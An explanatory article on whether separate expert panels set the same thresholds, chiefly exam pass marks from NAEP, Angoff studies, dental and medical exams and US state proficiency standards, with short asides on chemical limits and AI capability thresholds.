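# Would another expert panel set the same hazard threshold?

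## What reproducibility of a threshold means and how it is measured

A threshold is the point on a scale at which something is treated differently, such as when a failing mark becomes a pass, a permitted exposure becomes forbidden, or extra safeguards are required. Measurement alone rarely determines this point, so examining boards, health agencies and technology companies convene panels of experts to recommend one. Inter-panel reproducibility is how closely separate panels agree when they answer the same question using the same procedure. When it is poor, the outcome for anyone near the threshold depends partly on who was on the panel.

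The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal programme that tests samples of schoolchildren, provides fairly direct evidence on whether another panel would set the same threshold. In 1992 it needed cut scores, the test scores that separate one level of achievement from the next, for its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels. *The Validity and Credibility of the Achievement Levels* (Linn, Koretz and colleagues, 1991), part of a study of NAEP's validity ordered by Congress, had examined whether the mathematics levels set for the 1990 assessment were reasonable and technically adequate. For the 1992 exercise the contractor, the testing company ACT, divided its panellists into two groups. Both groups followed the same steps, but each used a different half of the test questions, and ACT made the halves as equivalent as it could. The groups' cut scores differed by half a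 point for the Proficient level in twelfth-grade mathematics and by about 17.5 points for the Advanced level in fourth-grade reading, on a scale where pupils' reading scores had a standard deviation of roughly 49. These gaps are calculated from the standard errors in the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), a later review of the exercise, since with two groups the standard error is half the distance between them. Over all eighteen cut scores, the gap averaged about 6 points in mathematics and 9 in reading.

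The same contractor, using the same procedure, obtained near-perfect agreement between groups on one threshold and a wide gap on another. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because the groups did not see the same ones. The rest comes from the panelists and what happened during the sessions.

### The lines that panels draw

Cut scores have been studied the longest, largely because a testing body can give the same questions to a second group of judges. Most of the evidence concerns the Angoff method. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate answers it correctly. The sum of those probabilities is the judge's cut score, and the average across judges is the panel's. In the modified version that NAEP used, judges went through three rounds. Between rounds, they saw how their figures compared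 with their colleagues' and discussed the differences.

To set a chemical limit, a panel of toxicologists chooses a point of departure, a dose taken from a study (often the highest dose at which animals showed no harm). It then divides that dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for gaps in knowledge and for differences between species and between people. The result may be a tolerable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that the panel judges safe to consume every day for life. It may also be an occupational exposure limit, the highest concentration in workplace air that an organization permits or recommends.

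Capability thresholds for artificial intelligence are the newest of the three, and they are usually written as sentences rather than numbers. A developer describes a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and says it will require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level. Developers word these descriptions differently, so it is hard even to tell whether two of them have set the same threshold.

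### Agreement, stability and correctness

Within-panel agreement is how closely the members of one panel agree with each other. It is easy to calculate, so most published exercises report it. In the 1992 NAEP mathematics panels, the standard deviation of judges' cut scores after the final round ran from 12.7 to 18.5 points, which is 32 to 46 per cent of the standard deviation among pupils. Lorrie Shepard, who led an outside evaluation, told Education Week (1993) that the judges differed from each other almost as much as students did on the whole test. The final-round figures show less disagreement than that, but it is still large. The National Academies note that with a standard deviation of 14 points, the middle two-thirds of judges cover a range of 28 points, about the distance between pupils at the 25th and 50th percentiles.

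Inter-panel reproducibility cannot be inferred from such figures, as the two cut scores described at the start show. The judges' standard deviations were similar, at 13.9 for the Proficient level in twelfth-grade mathematics and 14.2 for the Advanced level in fourth-grade reading. Yet the gap between the groups was half a point in one case and 17.5 in the other. With only two groups, chance could account for a good part of that contrast, but the judges' spread still gave no indication of which cut score the groups would disagree on.

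A panel's consistency with itself over time is different from its agreement with other panels. If the same twelve people reconvene a year later and choose the same mark, they have shown that their view is settled or that they remember what they chose. They also bring back any bias they shared the first year. Records of annual exams tend to mix this kind of stability with agreement between panels, because the membership changes a little each year. For example, about 80,000 students a year took the School Certificate in New South Wales. MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging in a modified-Angoff Standards Setting*, converted five years of its cut scores to a common scale to remove differences in the difficulty of the papers. The cut score for the top band in English stayed between 86 and 89 marks from 1998 to 2002. The mathematics cut score between the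 second and third bands from the bottom went from 30 to 24, 27, 18.8 and 20.7. Six to nine teachers typically judged each subject. Some of the movement presumably reflects different teachers and some of it different years, but the two effects can't be separated in these records. Judges could also learn the previous year's published percentages, which may have made successive panels' cut scores more similar.

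None of these kinds of agreement shows that a threshold is in the right place. The measurement specialist Michael Kane, whom the National Academies quote, argued that consistent results are not compelling evidence for a cut score but do remove one objection to it, because inconsistent results would not justify any conclusion. Panels that share a source of error can agree closely and all be wrong. For example, two groups of toxicologists who rely on the same animal study with a miscalculated dose will set matching limits that are wrong by the same factor.

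In NAEP, agreement between panels would have been poor evidence that a threshold was in the right place. When evaluators calculated the fourth-grade mathematics threshold for Basic from multiple-choice questions alone, it was 190.8, a score that 80 per cent of pupils reached. From short-answer questions alone, it was 218.3, which 52 per cent reached. The judges had used the Angoff method for both. Later work repeatedly found similar gaps between question formats in different subjects, and nobody has explained them. A new panel given only multiple-choice questions might well set a threshold near 190, and a new panel given only short-answer questions might well set one near 218. Each panel would agree with the earlier result for its format, but at least one of the thresholds would be misplaced unless "Basic" means something different for each format.

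It is also harder to say what "correct" means for some thresholds than for others. A chemical limit refers at least partly to a fact, how much of a substance harms people, even if nobody knows that amount precisely. Many specialists in exam standards doubt that a true cut score exists, and they judge a standard-setting exercise by whether the panel followed a sound procedure. On that view, reproducibility matters more because there is little else to check the cut score against.

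### Where the line lies, and whether a case has crossed it

Two panels may reach different verdicts on the same case because they set different thresholds, or because they set the same threshold but interpreted the case differently. With a machine-scored exam, panels can disagree only about the threshold, because a computer can apply the cut score once it is set. Chemical limits are similar, except for errors in sampling the air or food. When a threshold is described in words, both kinds of disagreement are possible, and someone who sees only the verdicts may not be able to tell which occurred.

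Linacre's *A Standard Setting Exercise* analyses experts' pass or fail verdicts on a set of examination papers. It measures each expert's severity, in effect how good a paper had to be for that expert to pass it, separately from each paper's position on the same scale. Most of the experts would pass papers originally rated 6 or more, so they roughly agreed on the line. But they were more confident in passing one writer rated 6 than another rated 11. The problem was in the papers' ratings, and moving the pass mark would not have fixed it.

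A written standard can fail at the second step, when people apply it, even if everyone accepts the wording. Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995), in *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions*, asked mathematics educators to match test questions to the official descriptions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The educators did not agree, and the researchers concluded that the criteria were "too ill-defined". Similarly, two AI developers could adopt an identically worded capability threshold and still disagree about whether a particular model meets it.

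### A model of the error in a cut score

Statisticians measure inter-panel reproducibility with the standard error of the cut score, the typical distance between the cut score obtained and the average that many repetitions of the exercise would give. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, approached the problem through generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the total variation in a measurement among its sources. In its simplest form the model treats each judge's figure as the sum of three parts. One is the long-run average over all the panels that might have met. Another is the panel effect, a push up or down that everyone in the room shares. The last is the judge's personal deviation. Leaving aside variation that comes from the choice of questions, the squared standard error is then

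SE² = (panel variance ÷ number of panels) + (judge variance ÷ total number of judges).

Suppose the panel effect has a standard deviation of 3 points and judgments within a panel have a standard deviation of 6. An exam board that convenes one panel of 10 and uses only the spread of its judges would report a standard error of 6 ÷ √10, or 1.9 points. The true standard error, which includes the panel effect, is √(9 + 3.6), or 3.55 points, almost twice as large.

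| Design (invented figures) | Judges in total | Error from judges' spread alone | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of 10 | 10 | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| One panel of 40 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Two panels of 10 | 20 | 1.34 | 2.51 |
| Four panels of 10 | 40 | 0.95 | 1.77 |

Increasing the single panel from 10 judges to 40 reduces the real error only from 3.55 to 3.15, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 3, because they all share one panel effect. Averaging two panels of 10 gives a smaller error with half as many people. The reported error also becomes more misleading as the panel grows. For 40 judges it is 0.95, less than a third of the real error. Under these assumptions, two panels of 10 would set thresholds about 4 points apart on average, while the board would expect a difference of about 2 based on its reported error.

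A doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii, *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013), concluded that about 10 judges are enough for procedures like the one it examined. Ten may well be enough to steady an average over individual judges, but adding judges to a panel does not reduce the variation due to the panel itself.

### Why one panel cannot reveal its own panel effect

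An analyst measures the spread within a panel by subtracting the panel's average from each judge's figure. This removes the panel effect, which is present in every judge's figure and therefore in the average. If a forceful chair raises every judge's figure by 10 points, the spread does not change. The same is true of a shift caused by how the facilitator explains the task, or by the description of a borderline candidate that the group settles on in its first hour.

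Discussion makes the difficulty worse. It narrows the spread of judgments within a panel, but the point on which judges converge may differ between panels. MacCann and Stanley saw the extreme case in their state's Year 12 exams, where all the judges in some courses settled on identical cut scores after discussion. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores divided by the square root of the number of judges, would then give a standard error of zero. The formula assumes that judges decide independently, which they no longer do after discussion. MacCann and Stanley concluded that the only valid remedy is to repeat the whole process with additional, independent teams and observe how much the teams' averages vary, but they thought this too expensive to do regularly.

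They could, however, compare the formula, applied to first-round judgements made before any discussion, with the year-to-year variation of the final lines in the School Certificate. For five of the ten cut scores, the lines moved more than the formula implied. The largest discrepancy in marks was in mathematics, at the line that drifted from 30 to 20.7, where the formula gave a standard error of 2.71 and the observed value was 4.55. Taken at face value, that leaves a further source of variation with a standard deviation of about 3.7 marks, larger than the error the formula gives. In English, the line for the second-highest band moved less than half as much as the formula implied. Five annual values give an unreliable estimate of any standard deviation, and these data do not separate differences between panels from differences between years, so they are better evidence that the formula can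 mislead than of how large the panel effect usually is. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) had three panels for each of six exercises. They found a large panel effect in four of the exercises and advised treating the spread in a single panel as a lower bound.

### What two panels can and cannot establish

A second panel shows the panel effect, but only roughly. Brennan (2002), in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only Two Observations*, briefly proves that the estimated standard error of the average of two results is half the difference between them. He first supplied the proof for ACT's work on achievement levels in the 1990s. Because of this result, we can recover the NAEP gaps by doubling the published standard errors.

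The estimate is unbiased when squared but very unstable. If panel results follow a bell curve, about 38 times in 100 two panels will by chance land so close together that the estimate is less than half the true standard error. The half-point gap in twelfth-grade mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is reproducible. Brennan also attaches 68 per cent confidence to the interval between the two results, which would be right if the standard error were known in advance but is too high when it is estimated from two panels. The interval contains the long-run average only half the time, because two independent results are as likely to fall on the same side of that average as on opposite sides. The same correction applies to the range of 257 to 293 that the National Academies give as a 95 per cent interval for Advanced reading in fourth grade. An interval built that way from two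 groups contains the long-run average closer to 70 per cent of the time.

Measured reproducibility also depends on how much of the exercise the second panel repeats. Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests*, describes American teacher-licensing exams for which the Educational Testing Service convened two panels per test. On 16 tests the standard error averaged 1.29 points, so the panels typically finished about 2.6 points apart. But the second panel had the same facilitator and received the first panel's written description of the minimally qualified teacher, because the aim was to vary the people and hold the expectation constant. The result shows that different educators set similar passing scores when given the same description. It doesn't show whether a second panel writing its own description would have described the same teacher, and a change of description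 could easily shift the passing score more than a change of judges.

### Measuring agreement on verdicts and on chemical limits

Standard errors suit thresholds that are points on a common scale. When panels sort cases into categories instead, researchers often use kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. In another invented example, two panels each judge whether 100 cases have crossed a hazard threshold.

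| | Panel B: crossed | Panel B: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel A: crossed** | 10 | 10 |
| **Panel A: not crossed** | 10 | 70 |

The panels agree on 80 of the 100 cases. Each panel calls only 20 per cent of cases dangerous, so two panels assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If each panel had called half the cases dangerous, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on how rare the dangerous category is, and a low kappa for rare events need not mean that the experts were careless.

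The cells where the panels differ are more informative than kappa. In this table the disagreements run equally in both directions, which suggests that the panels read individual cases differently. If panel A had called all 20 disputed cases dangerous and panel B had called none of them dangerous, kappa would have been much the same, at 0.41, but the likelier explanation would be that panel A had set a stricter threshold.

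Chemical limits should be compared as ratios, because a gap of one part per million is trivial between limits of 100 and 101 but substantial between limits of 1 and 2. Panels also derive the limits by dividing a dose, the point of departure, by uncertainty factors, so their disagreements multiply. If one panel chooses a point of departure five times lower than another's and an uncertainty factor three times larger, its limit will be fifteen times stricter. If it pairs the lower dose with a factor three times smaller, the limits will differ by a factor of only 1.7, even though the panels disagree substantially about both the dose and the factor. Ratios can be very large, as with bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, for which European and German experts arrived at tolerable intakes about a thousandfold apart. Taking logarithms turns ratios back into differences, so the variance model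 applies as before, with a panel effect that multiplies the limit instead of adding to it.

### Cases near the line

The consequences of a disagreement between panels depend on how many cases fall between their thresholds, not just on how far apart the thresholds are. NAEP evaluators recalculated the fourth-grade mathematics thresholds using only the easy questions and then only the difficult ones. The Basic threshold moved by 18.4 points, from 187.4 to 205.8, and the share of pupils reaching it fell from 82 to 66 per cent. The Advanced threshold moved further, by 22.8 points, but the share reaching it fell only from 10 to 2 per cent because fewer pupils scored near it.

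When a threshold shifts slightly, the proportion of cases that change category is roughly the size of the shift multiplied by the density of cases at the threshold. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points, close to that of the NAEP mathematics scale, moving the threshold by one point reclassifies about 1 per cent of pupils at the centre and about 0.14 per cent two standard deviations out. The invented exam board's panels typically differ by 4 points. If its candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the pass mark is near their average, the choice of panel changes the result for about 16 per cent of them. If the two possible pass marks are 20 and 16 points below the average, so that nearly everyone passes, the choice changes the result for about 3 per cent.

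Rates of agreement on verdicts show the same dependence. The same two panels, with lines exactly 4 points apart, would agree on about 84 per cent of candidates in the first exam and 97 per cent in the second. Panels will disagree often if an organiser sends them only hard, borderline cases, and rarely if most of the cases are clear.

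## Exam pass marks set by more than one panel

Most exam boards convene only one panel to set a pass mark, so they never learn what another would have chosen. A few boards and researchers have convened two or more, and the panels' pass marks ranged from almost identical to more than 16 percentage points apart on the same questions. Most of these exercises used the Angoff method.

### Where two Angoff panels can diverge

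The judges usually begin by taking the test themselves, then describe the candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Tannenbaum explains that in the American teacher-licensing exercises run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), small groups draft descriptions separately and the full panel merges them, which takes about two hours. The agreed wording tends to be general. One description asks that a new teacher "understands how learner variables and areas of exceptionality affect student learning", and two panels could easily read different levels of skill into that sentence. Judges can also picture the wrong candidate. *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items* (Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow, 2010) describes a Canadian dental exercise in which one judge admitted to thinking of the average candidate instead of the weakest one who should pass.

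The judges then estimate this candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Some boards simplify the task by asking only for yes or no, or for yes, no or maybe. People are not very good at these estimates. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* reports that panel members tended to underestimate the difficulty of hard questions and overestimate the difficulty of easy ones, whichever method they used. However, an error that all judges share does not necessarily lead two panels to set different pass marks.

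When the judges discuss their first ratings, many boards also show them performance data, such as the share of real candidates who answered each question correctly and the share who would fail at the provisional mark. Two panels' second ratings can differ because their discussions go differently or because one panel sees data that the other does not.

Some of these sources of divergence matter much more than others. On a 100-question test, if one judge persuades the whole panel to raise its estimate for one question by 20 percentage points, the pass mark rises by only 0.2 marks. If the panel pictures a slightly stronger candidate and so adds 5 percentage points to every estimate, the pass mark rises by 5 marks. Two panels can rank the questions in the same order of difficulty and still set different pass marks, so a high correlation between their ratings does not by itself show that their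 thresholds match.

### Exercises repeated with a second or third panel

The broadest test covers the six exercises that Clauser and colleagues studied, each with three panels. The panel effect was large in four exercises and negligible in some of the others. Boards that rely on one panel implicitly assume that panels vary only modestly, but Clauser and colleagues noted that there was little evidence for this. Each panel met on its own occasion, so the measured panel effect also includes any other differences between the sessions.

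Three panels give only a rough estimate of how much panels vary. If panel averages follow a bell curve, the variance calculated from three of them will be less than a tenth of its true value about one time in ten. Chance could therefore partly explain the negligible panel effects in some exercises, but it less easily explains why four of the six effects were large.

Testing organisations have reported much closer agreement. ETS convened two panels for each of 16 teacher-licensing tests, and the standard errors that Tannenbaum gives imply that the two panels' recommended pass marks differed by 0.9 to 4.3 points. He used a rule of thumb that a standard error below 2.5 means other panels would recommend comparable marks, and all 16 tests met it. The rule is fairly generous, since two panels can meet it with marks almost 5 points apart, and ETS was assessing its own procedure.

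Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, compared two panels of 14 to 23 judges on each of nine national licensing tests for educators to see whether judgments about questions and passing scores replicate across panels. Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, report that the panels differed minimally in their ratings of individual questions and in their final marks, with or without discussion. They also describe a 1992 study by Norcini and Shea, in which four panels set pass marks for two medical exams six months apart. The panels' average ratings of the questions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97. When Norcini and Shea repeated the exercise two years later without performance data, individual estimates varied somewhat, but the average pass marks stayed close to the earlier ones.

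A Swedish study found close agreement under conditions that look less favourable. Dentists trained outside the European Union must pass a theory exam before they can practise in Sweden, and teachers at one institution, the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, set its pass mark. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels* (Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether another dental school would have set the same mark. Ten clinical teachers from Malmö University, none of whom had used the Angoff method before, judged the 267 questions from three past exams. The Stockholm panels had 10 to 12 members. Every judge worked alone from written instructions, without training or meetings, and answered yes, no or maybe for each question, with maybe counting as 0.3 of a mark.

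The Stockholm panels' pass marks ranged from 73 to 75 per cent and the Malmö panel's from 72 to 74 per cent. Their ratings of the questions correlated at 0.88. Since each exam had 85 or 91 questions, a difference of one percentage point is about one question.

In prosthodontics, though, the branch of dentistry that deals with crowns and dentures, the two panels agreed closely about which questions a barely competent dentist should find hard, but their ratings did not match how candidates performed. The panels' ratings also correlated with each other at 0.88, but their correlation with candidates' performance was only 0.15 for Stockholm and 0.06 for Malmö. Dalum and colleagues suggest that some questions covered material that Swedish schools teach and other countries leave to specialists. If so, the panels may have been describing a Swedish dentist correctly. But the figures would look much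 the same if both panels had misjudged the questions in the same way.

The Canadian exercise is more equivocal, because the two panels' pass marks were close but the gap between them nearly doubled the failure rate. Buckendahl and colleagues divided 35 dentists and dental educators into panels of 18 and 17, balanced for experience and background. The panels trained together and jointly discussed the minimally competent candidate. One panel then gave yes-or-no Angoff ratings for all 300 questions on the national licensing exam, while the other rated a random half of them, and the researchers doubled its total. The final marks were 214.1 for the first panel and 204.4 for the second, a gap of 3.2 per cent of the available marks. Of the 550 people who had sat the exam, 10.5 per cent would have failed at the higher mark and 5.6 per cent at the lower, a difference of about 27 people.

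That result is weaker evidence of a panel effect than it appears. The half-length test was slightly harder, which would account for 2 or 3 of the points. The judges also differed widely among themselves, with standard deviations of 16 or 17 marks. With that much variation, two panels drawn from the same pool would end up this far apart by chance nearly one time in ten.

Both panels then set a pass mark for the full exam using a different method, called Bookmark. The organisers sort the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below two in three. On the same questions, the panels' average marks were 216.3 and 218.4, about 2 marks apart, and would have failed 12.4 and 13.6 per cent of candidates. The medians, 218 and 213, were further apart, and by that measure the second panel was more lenient. Before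 the judges saw how many candidates would fail, the panels had set marks of 225.2 and 226.7. Both panels lowered their marks by 8 to 9 after seeing this, so their agreement on the final mark partly reflects a shared reaction to the failure rate.

### Sixteen points apart on the same questions

Ho and colleagues' own experiment found the widest gap between panels. They recruited twelve dental specialists who taught final-year students at the National University of Malaysia and divided them into two panels of six, matched for sex, ethnicity, academic rank, experience and specialism. All twelve were new to standard setting and trained together. The panels then worked in separate rooms, rating 20 multiple-choice and 10 short-answer questions from a past final-year paper in three rounds, with discussion before the last.

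The judges on each panel first gave Angoff ratings and then used the Ebel method, in which they sorted questions into a grid by difficulty and importance and applied an expected success rate to each cell. For example, they expected a borderline student to answer 80 per cent of easy, essential questions correctly, but only 10 per cent of difficult questions on additional material.

| Questions and method | Panel A's mark (%) | Panel B's mark (%) | Gap |
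|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Angoff | 49.29 | 65.83 | 16.54 |
| Multiple choice, Ebel | 47.38 | 55.92 | 8.54 |
| Short answer, Angoff | 52.00 | 56.68 | 4.68 |
| Short answer, Ebel | 48.25 | 47.83 | 0.42 |

With the Angoff method, every judge in panel B set a higher multiple-choice mark than every judge in panel A. This follows from the test statistic that Ho and colleagues report, which is as large as two groups of six can produce. The standard deviations within the panels were 2.71 and 1.91 points, so either panel on its own would have reported a standard error of about 1 point. The gap between the panels' marks was roughly twelve times the gap expected from those figures. Clauser and colleagues advise treating a single panel's spread as a lower bound, and this case fits that advice unusually well.

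Here, stronger agreement within panels went with a larger gap between them. Ho and colleagues rated the consistency of the judges as good in both panels for the multiple-choice questions, where the panels were furthest apart under the Angoff method. On the short-answer questions, panel B's judges agreed poorly with each other, yet their average was within 5 points of panel A's. Ho and colleagues describe the short-answer marks as consistent across panels because the difference was not statistically significant, but with six judges on each panel, a real difference of 4 or 5 points could easily fail to reach significance.

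They suggest that plausible wrong answers made it hard to predict how a borderline student would do on the multiple-choice questions. That would explain scattered ratings better than a shift common to all six members of a panel. Other differences between the panels could have produced such a shift. The lead researcher moderated panel A, and a specialist in educational measurement moderated panel B. Panel B's judges had a median of 21.5 years' teaching experience, compared with 14 in panel A. Panel A's marks also stayed close to 50 per cent, the university's existing fixed pass mark, for every method and format, so its members may have drifted towards a familiar number. The design cannot separate these possibilities because they all varied with the panel.

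### When schools set their own marks for shared questions

One organiser ran both panels in the experiments above, but in practice different institutions often set pass marks for the same material without coordination. For years each British medical school set its own final exams and pass marks, while drawing some questions from a common pool. *Variation in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge items at UK medical schools*, by Taylor, Melville and colleagues, compares the standards that the schools set independently for 55 shared multiple-choice questions in 2013–14 and 60 in 2014–15.

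*Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools* (Hope, Kluth and colleagues, 2021) reports that research on such questions shows significant, typically medium-sized differences between schools. Some students who passed at a lenient school would have failed at a stringent one. In practical exams, where students examine a patient or carry out a procedure at a series of stations, the standard for one station varied by up to 13 per cent between the most lenient and most stringent schools.

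The choice of judges cannot explain all of these gaps. *Exploring differences in individual and group judgements* draws on observations of standard-setting meetings and interviews with judges at British schools that had set low, medium and high standards. According to Hope and colleagues, follow-up work at some of the schools found that each had a highly individual procedure, shaped by the institution, the judges and the group. A second panel at the same school, following the school's own procedure, might well have set a pass mark closer to the first panel's than another school did.

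Australian schools differed even more in how they judged particular questions. For 49 shared multiple-choice questions, correlations between pairs of schools' ratings ranged from −0.12 to 0.63, far below the 0.88 between the Swedish universities. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* also found that the schools differed substantially in which methods they used and how they applied them. Panel members who were closely involved in the curriculum generally expected less of borderline students.

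Changing the method can move a pass mark a long way even when the judges stay the same. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, present a case adapted from a real school district, where one group of teachers set mathematics standards in three ways. The teachers' Angoff ratings put the cut-off for the second of four levels at 34 per cent. When the teachers sorted their own pupils into levels and the researchers set the cut-off between the groups' average scores, it was 48 per cent. For the top level, the Angoff cut-off was the higher one, at 95 per cent compared with 77 per cent from the sorting. The Angoff cut-off would have put 8 per cent of pupils in the top level, and the sorting cut-off 42 per cent. Comparisons between medical schools that use different methods therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect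 of the panel.

Schools may also disagree on pass marks because they teach different students. Hope and colleagues compared results on shared questions at 30 schools and found that in 2016–17 students in the highest-scoring third of a comparable group of schools averaged 85 per cent, against 76 per cent in the lowest-scoring third. They then modelled a single pass mark for everyone. A mark that failed 5 per cent of students at the top-scoring schools would have failed up to 40 per cent at low-scoring ones, while a mark that failed 5 per cent at the low-scoring schools would have failed almost nobody at the top. Judges who picture a borderline student presumably draw on the students they know, so they could choose different marks even if they all had the same idea of a safe doctor. The modelling shows how much failure rates would depend on the mark chosen, but it does not test whether judges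 think this way.

### State standards on one national scale

The largest comparison is between American states. Each state decides what score on its own test counts as "proficient" in reading or mathematics, and statisticians can translate those scores onto the NAEP scale. If 70 per cent of pupils in a school are proficient on the state test, statisticians find the NAEP score that 70 per cent of the school's pupils reach, then combine the results across schools. Yee and Cramer did this for 2022, the most recent year with full results, in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026).

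| Distance between highest and lowest state standard (NAEP points) | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade | 76 | 38 | 49 |
| Mathematics, fourth grade | 49 | 38 | 33 |
| Reading, eighth grade | 65 | 52 | 49 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade | 53 | 45 | 52 |

In fourth-grade reading, Virginia's standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 193, while those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island were equivalent to 242. This 49-point gap is much larger than the 30 points between NAEP's own Basic and Proficient levels. The same child could be rated proficient in Virginia but fall far short of proficient in Massachusetts or Rhode Island.

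The distance between the extremes overstates how much states usually differ, because it depends on the two most unusual states out of about fifty. The mapping study, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), comes from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP. Based on the individual scores in its technical notes, two states picked at random differed by an average of just under 10 points in fourth-grade reading. The two groups in NAEP's own 1992 reading exercise had finished about 9 points apart on average. The typical gap between states therefore does not prove anything beyond ordinary disagreement between panels.

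Some of the gap between states also comes from translating their pass marks into NAEP scores. Seven states gave the same reading test, from a consortium called Smarter Balanced, and used the same pass mark, yet the NAEP equivalents of their standards ranged from 221 to 228 in fourth grade and from 262 to 273 in eighth. NCES attributes such differences to what schools teach, to chance in the sampling of pupils and questions, and to differences in what the state test and NAEP cover. A gap of 5 or 10 points between two states may therefore not reflect any difference in their standards.

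### How much of the gap is policy

Changes in state standards over time give clearer evidence of policy. In 2013, 26 of the 48 states with comparable data had a fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP's Basic level. By 2019, only one did. If states had just replaced one set of judges with another, some standards would have risen and others fallen. Such a large shift in one direction suggests that states decided to expect more.

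Oklahoma has since lowered its standards. Its fourth-grade reading standard was among the highest in the country in 2022, equivalent to 240 on NAEP. In 2024 the state reported that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points in two years. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* explains that officials had lowered the standards without saying so when they released the results. State records showed that scores would otherwise have been level with 2023 or slightly lower. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, the latest available, Oklahoma's standard has dropped from the Proficient range to the Basic range in both fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. These classifications are provisional, and the final report changed the results for 11 states in the last round.

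In teacher licensing, a panel's recommendation can be compared with the official decision, because ETS panels only recommend a pass mark and each state's board then sets its own. Tannenbaum reports that when 13 states ran their own panels for 37 tests, the boards adopted marks that differed from the panels' recommendations by about 5 scaled points on average. After ETS began convening two panels drawn from many states, the average difference fell to about 1 point, across 26 states and 10 tests. Boards seem to have been more willing to accept a recommendation backed by two panels and many states, although the tests and most of the states differed between the two periods. The earlier figure shows that a substantial part of the variation in official pass marks can arise after the panel makes its recommendation.

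Pass marks for lawyers depend even less on a panel's judgment. Most American states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which scores every candidate on the same 400-point scale, but each state chooses its own pass mark. In 2025 these ranged from 260 to 270. A score of 265 was enough to pass in Minnesota (260), but not in New York (266) or Texas (270). State supreme courts generally make the final decision, and they consider the supply of lawyers and the protection of clients as well as advice on what a new lawyer should know. In 2020 California's Supreme Court lowered the pass mark for the state's own bar exam from 1440 to 1390 out of 2,000. The 10-point range in the national exam is therefore weak evidence of how far separate panels of lawyers would disagree.

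None of these comparisons shows what percentage of the gap policy explains. To calculate that, researchers would need each state's panel recommendation and the mark the state adopted, on a common scale, and preferably a second panel in each state. The teacher-licensing figures come closest, but the boards' changes are in scaled points and the gaps between panels are in points on the test, so the two cannot be compared directly.

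### Why some panels agree and others do not

The repeated-panel studies do not consistently support shared training, a common profession or the type of question as explanations for close agreement between panels.

| Exercise | Joint or matched training | Shared description of the borderline candidate | Performance data | Gap between panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US teacher tests (Tannenbaum) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 to 4.3 points |
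| Swedish dental exams (Dalum and colleagues) | None | Written instructions only | No | About 1 percentage point |
| Canadian dental exam, Angoff (Buckendahl and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.2 percentage points |
| Malaysian dental paper, multiple choice, Angoff (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | 16.5 percentage points |

The Swedish judges had no training, and their pass marks differed by a point. The Malaysian judges trained together, worked in the same faculty and agreed on a definition of the borderline student, but their pass marks differed by 16.5 points. Training may still help, but these cases show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for panels to agree. Access to performance data does not explain the difference between the studies either. Ho and colleagues suggest that such data helped produce the consistency in some earlier medical research, but the ETS panels agreed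 closely without it, on tests that nobody had yet taken.

A shared profession cannot explain why some panels agreed more closely than others, because nearly every panel had one. Dentists judged dental exams in Sweden, Canada and Malaysia, and medical teachers set the conflicting standards in Britain. Profession might matter a great deal if a board put dentists on one panel and patients on the other, but these studies did not try that. The evidence on question type is mixed. The Malaysian panels agreed more closely on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones, but most of the close agreement elsewhere came from tests made up largely of multiple-choice questions.

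Test length and panel size deserve more attention. The Malaysian panels had six judges and 20 multiple-choice questions, while the Swedish and Canadian panels had at least ten judges and at least 85 questions. If a panel misreads a few questions, its pass mark is affected more on a short test. Panel size is a less convincing explanation than test length, because the judges within each Malaysian panel agreed so closely that adding similar judges would hardly have changed the averages.

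Meeting in a room may also create some of the panel effect. The Swedish judges never discussed the questions with each other, so no moderator or dominant colleague could move a whole panel at once. Their averages could differ only because the individuals or the two universities differed. The Malaysian result fits this explanation, since something moved all six judges in one room. Tannenbaum and Kannan's results fit it less well, because their panels agreed whether or not their members had talked. One Swedish and one Malaysian comparison cannot settle the question.

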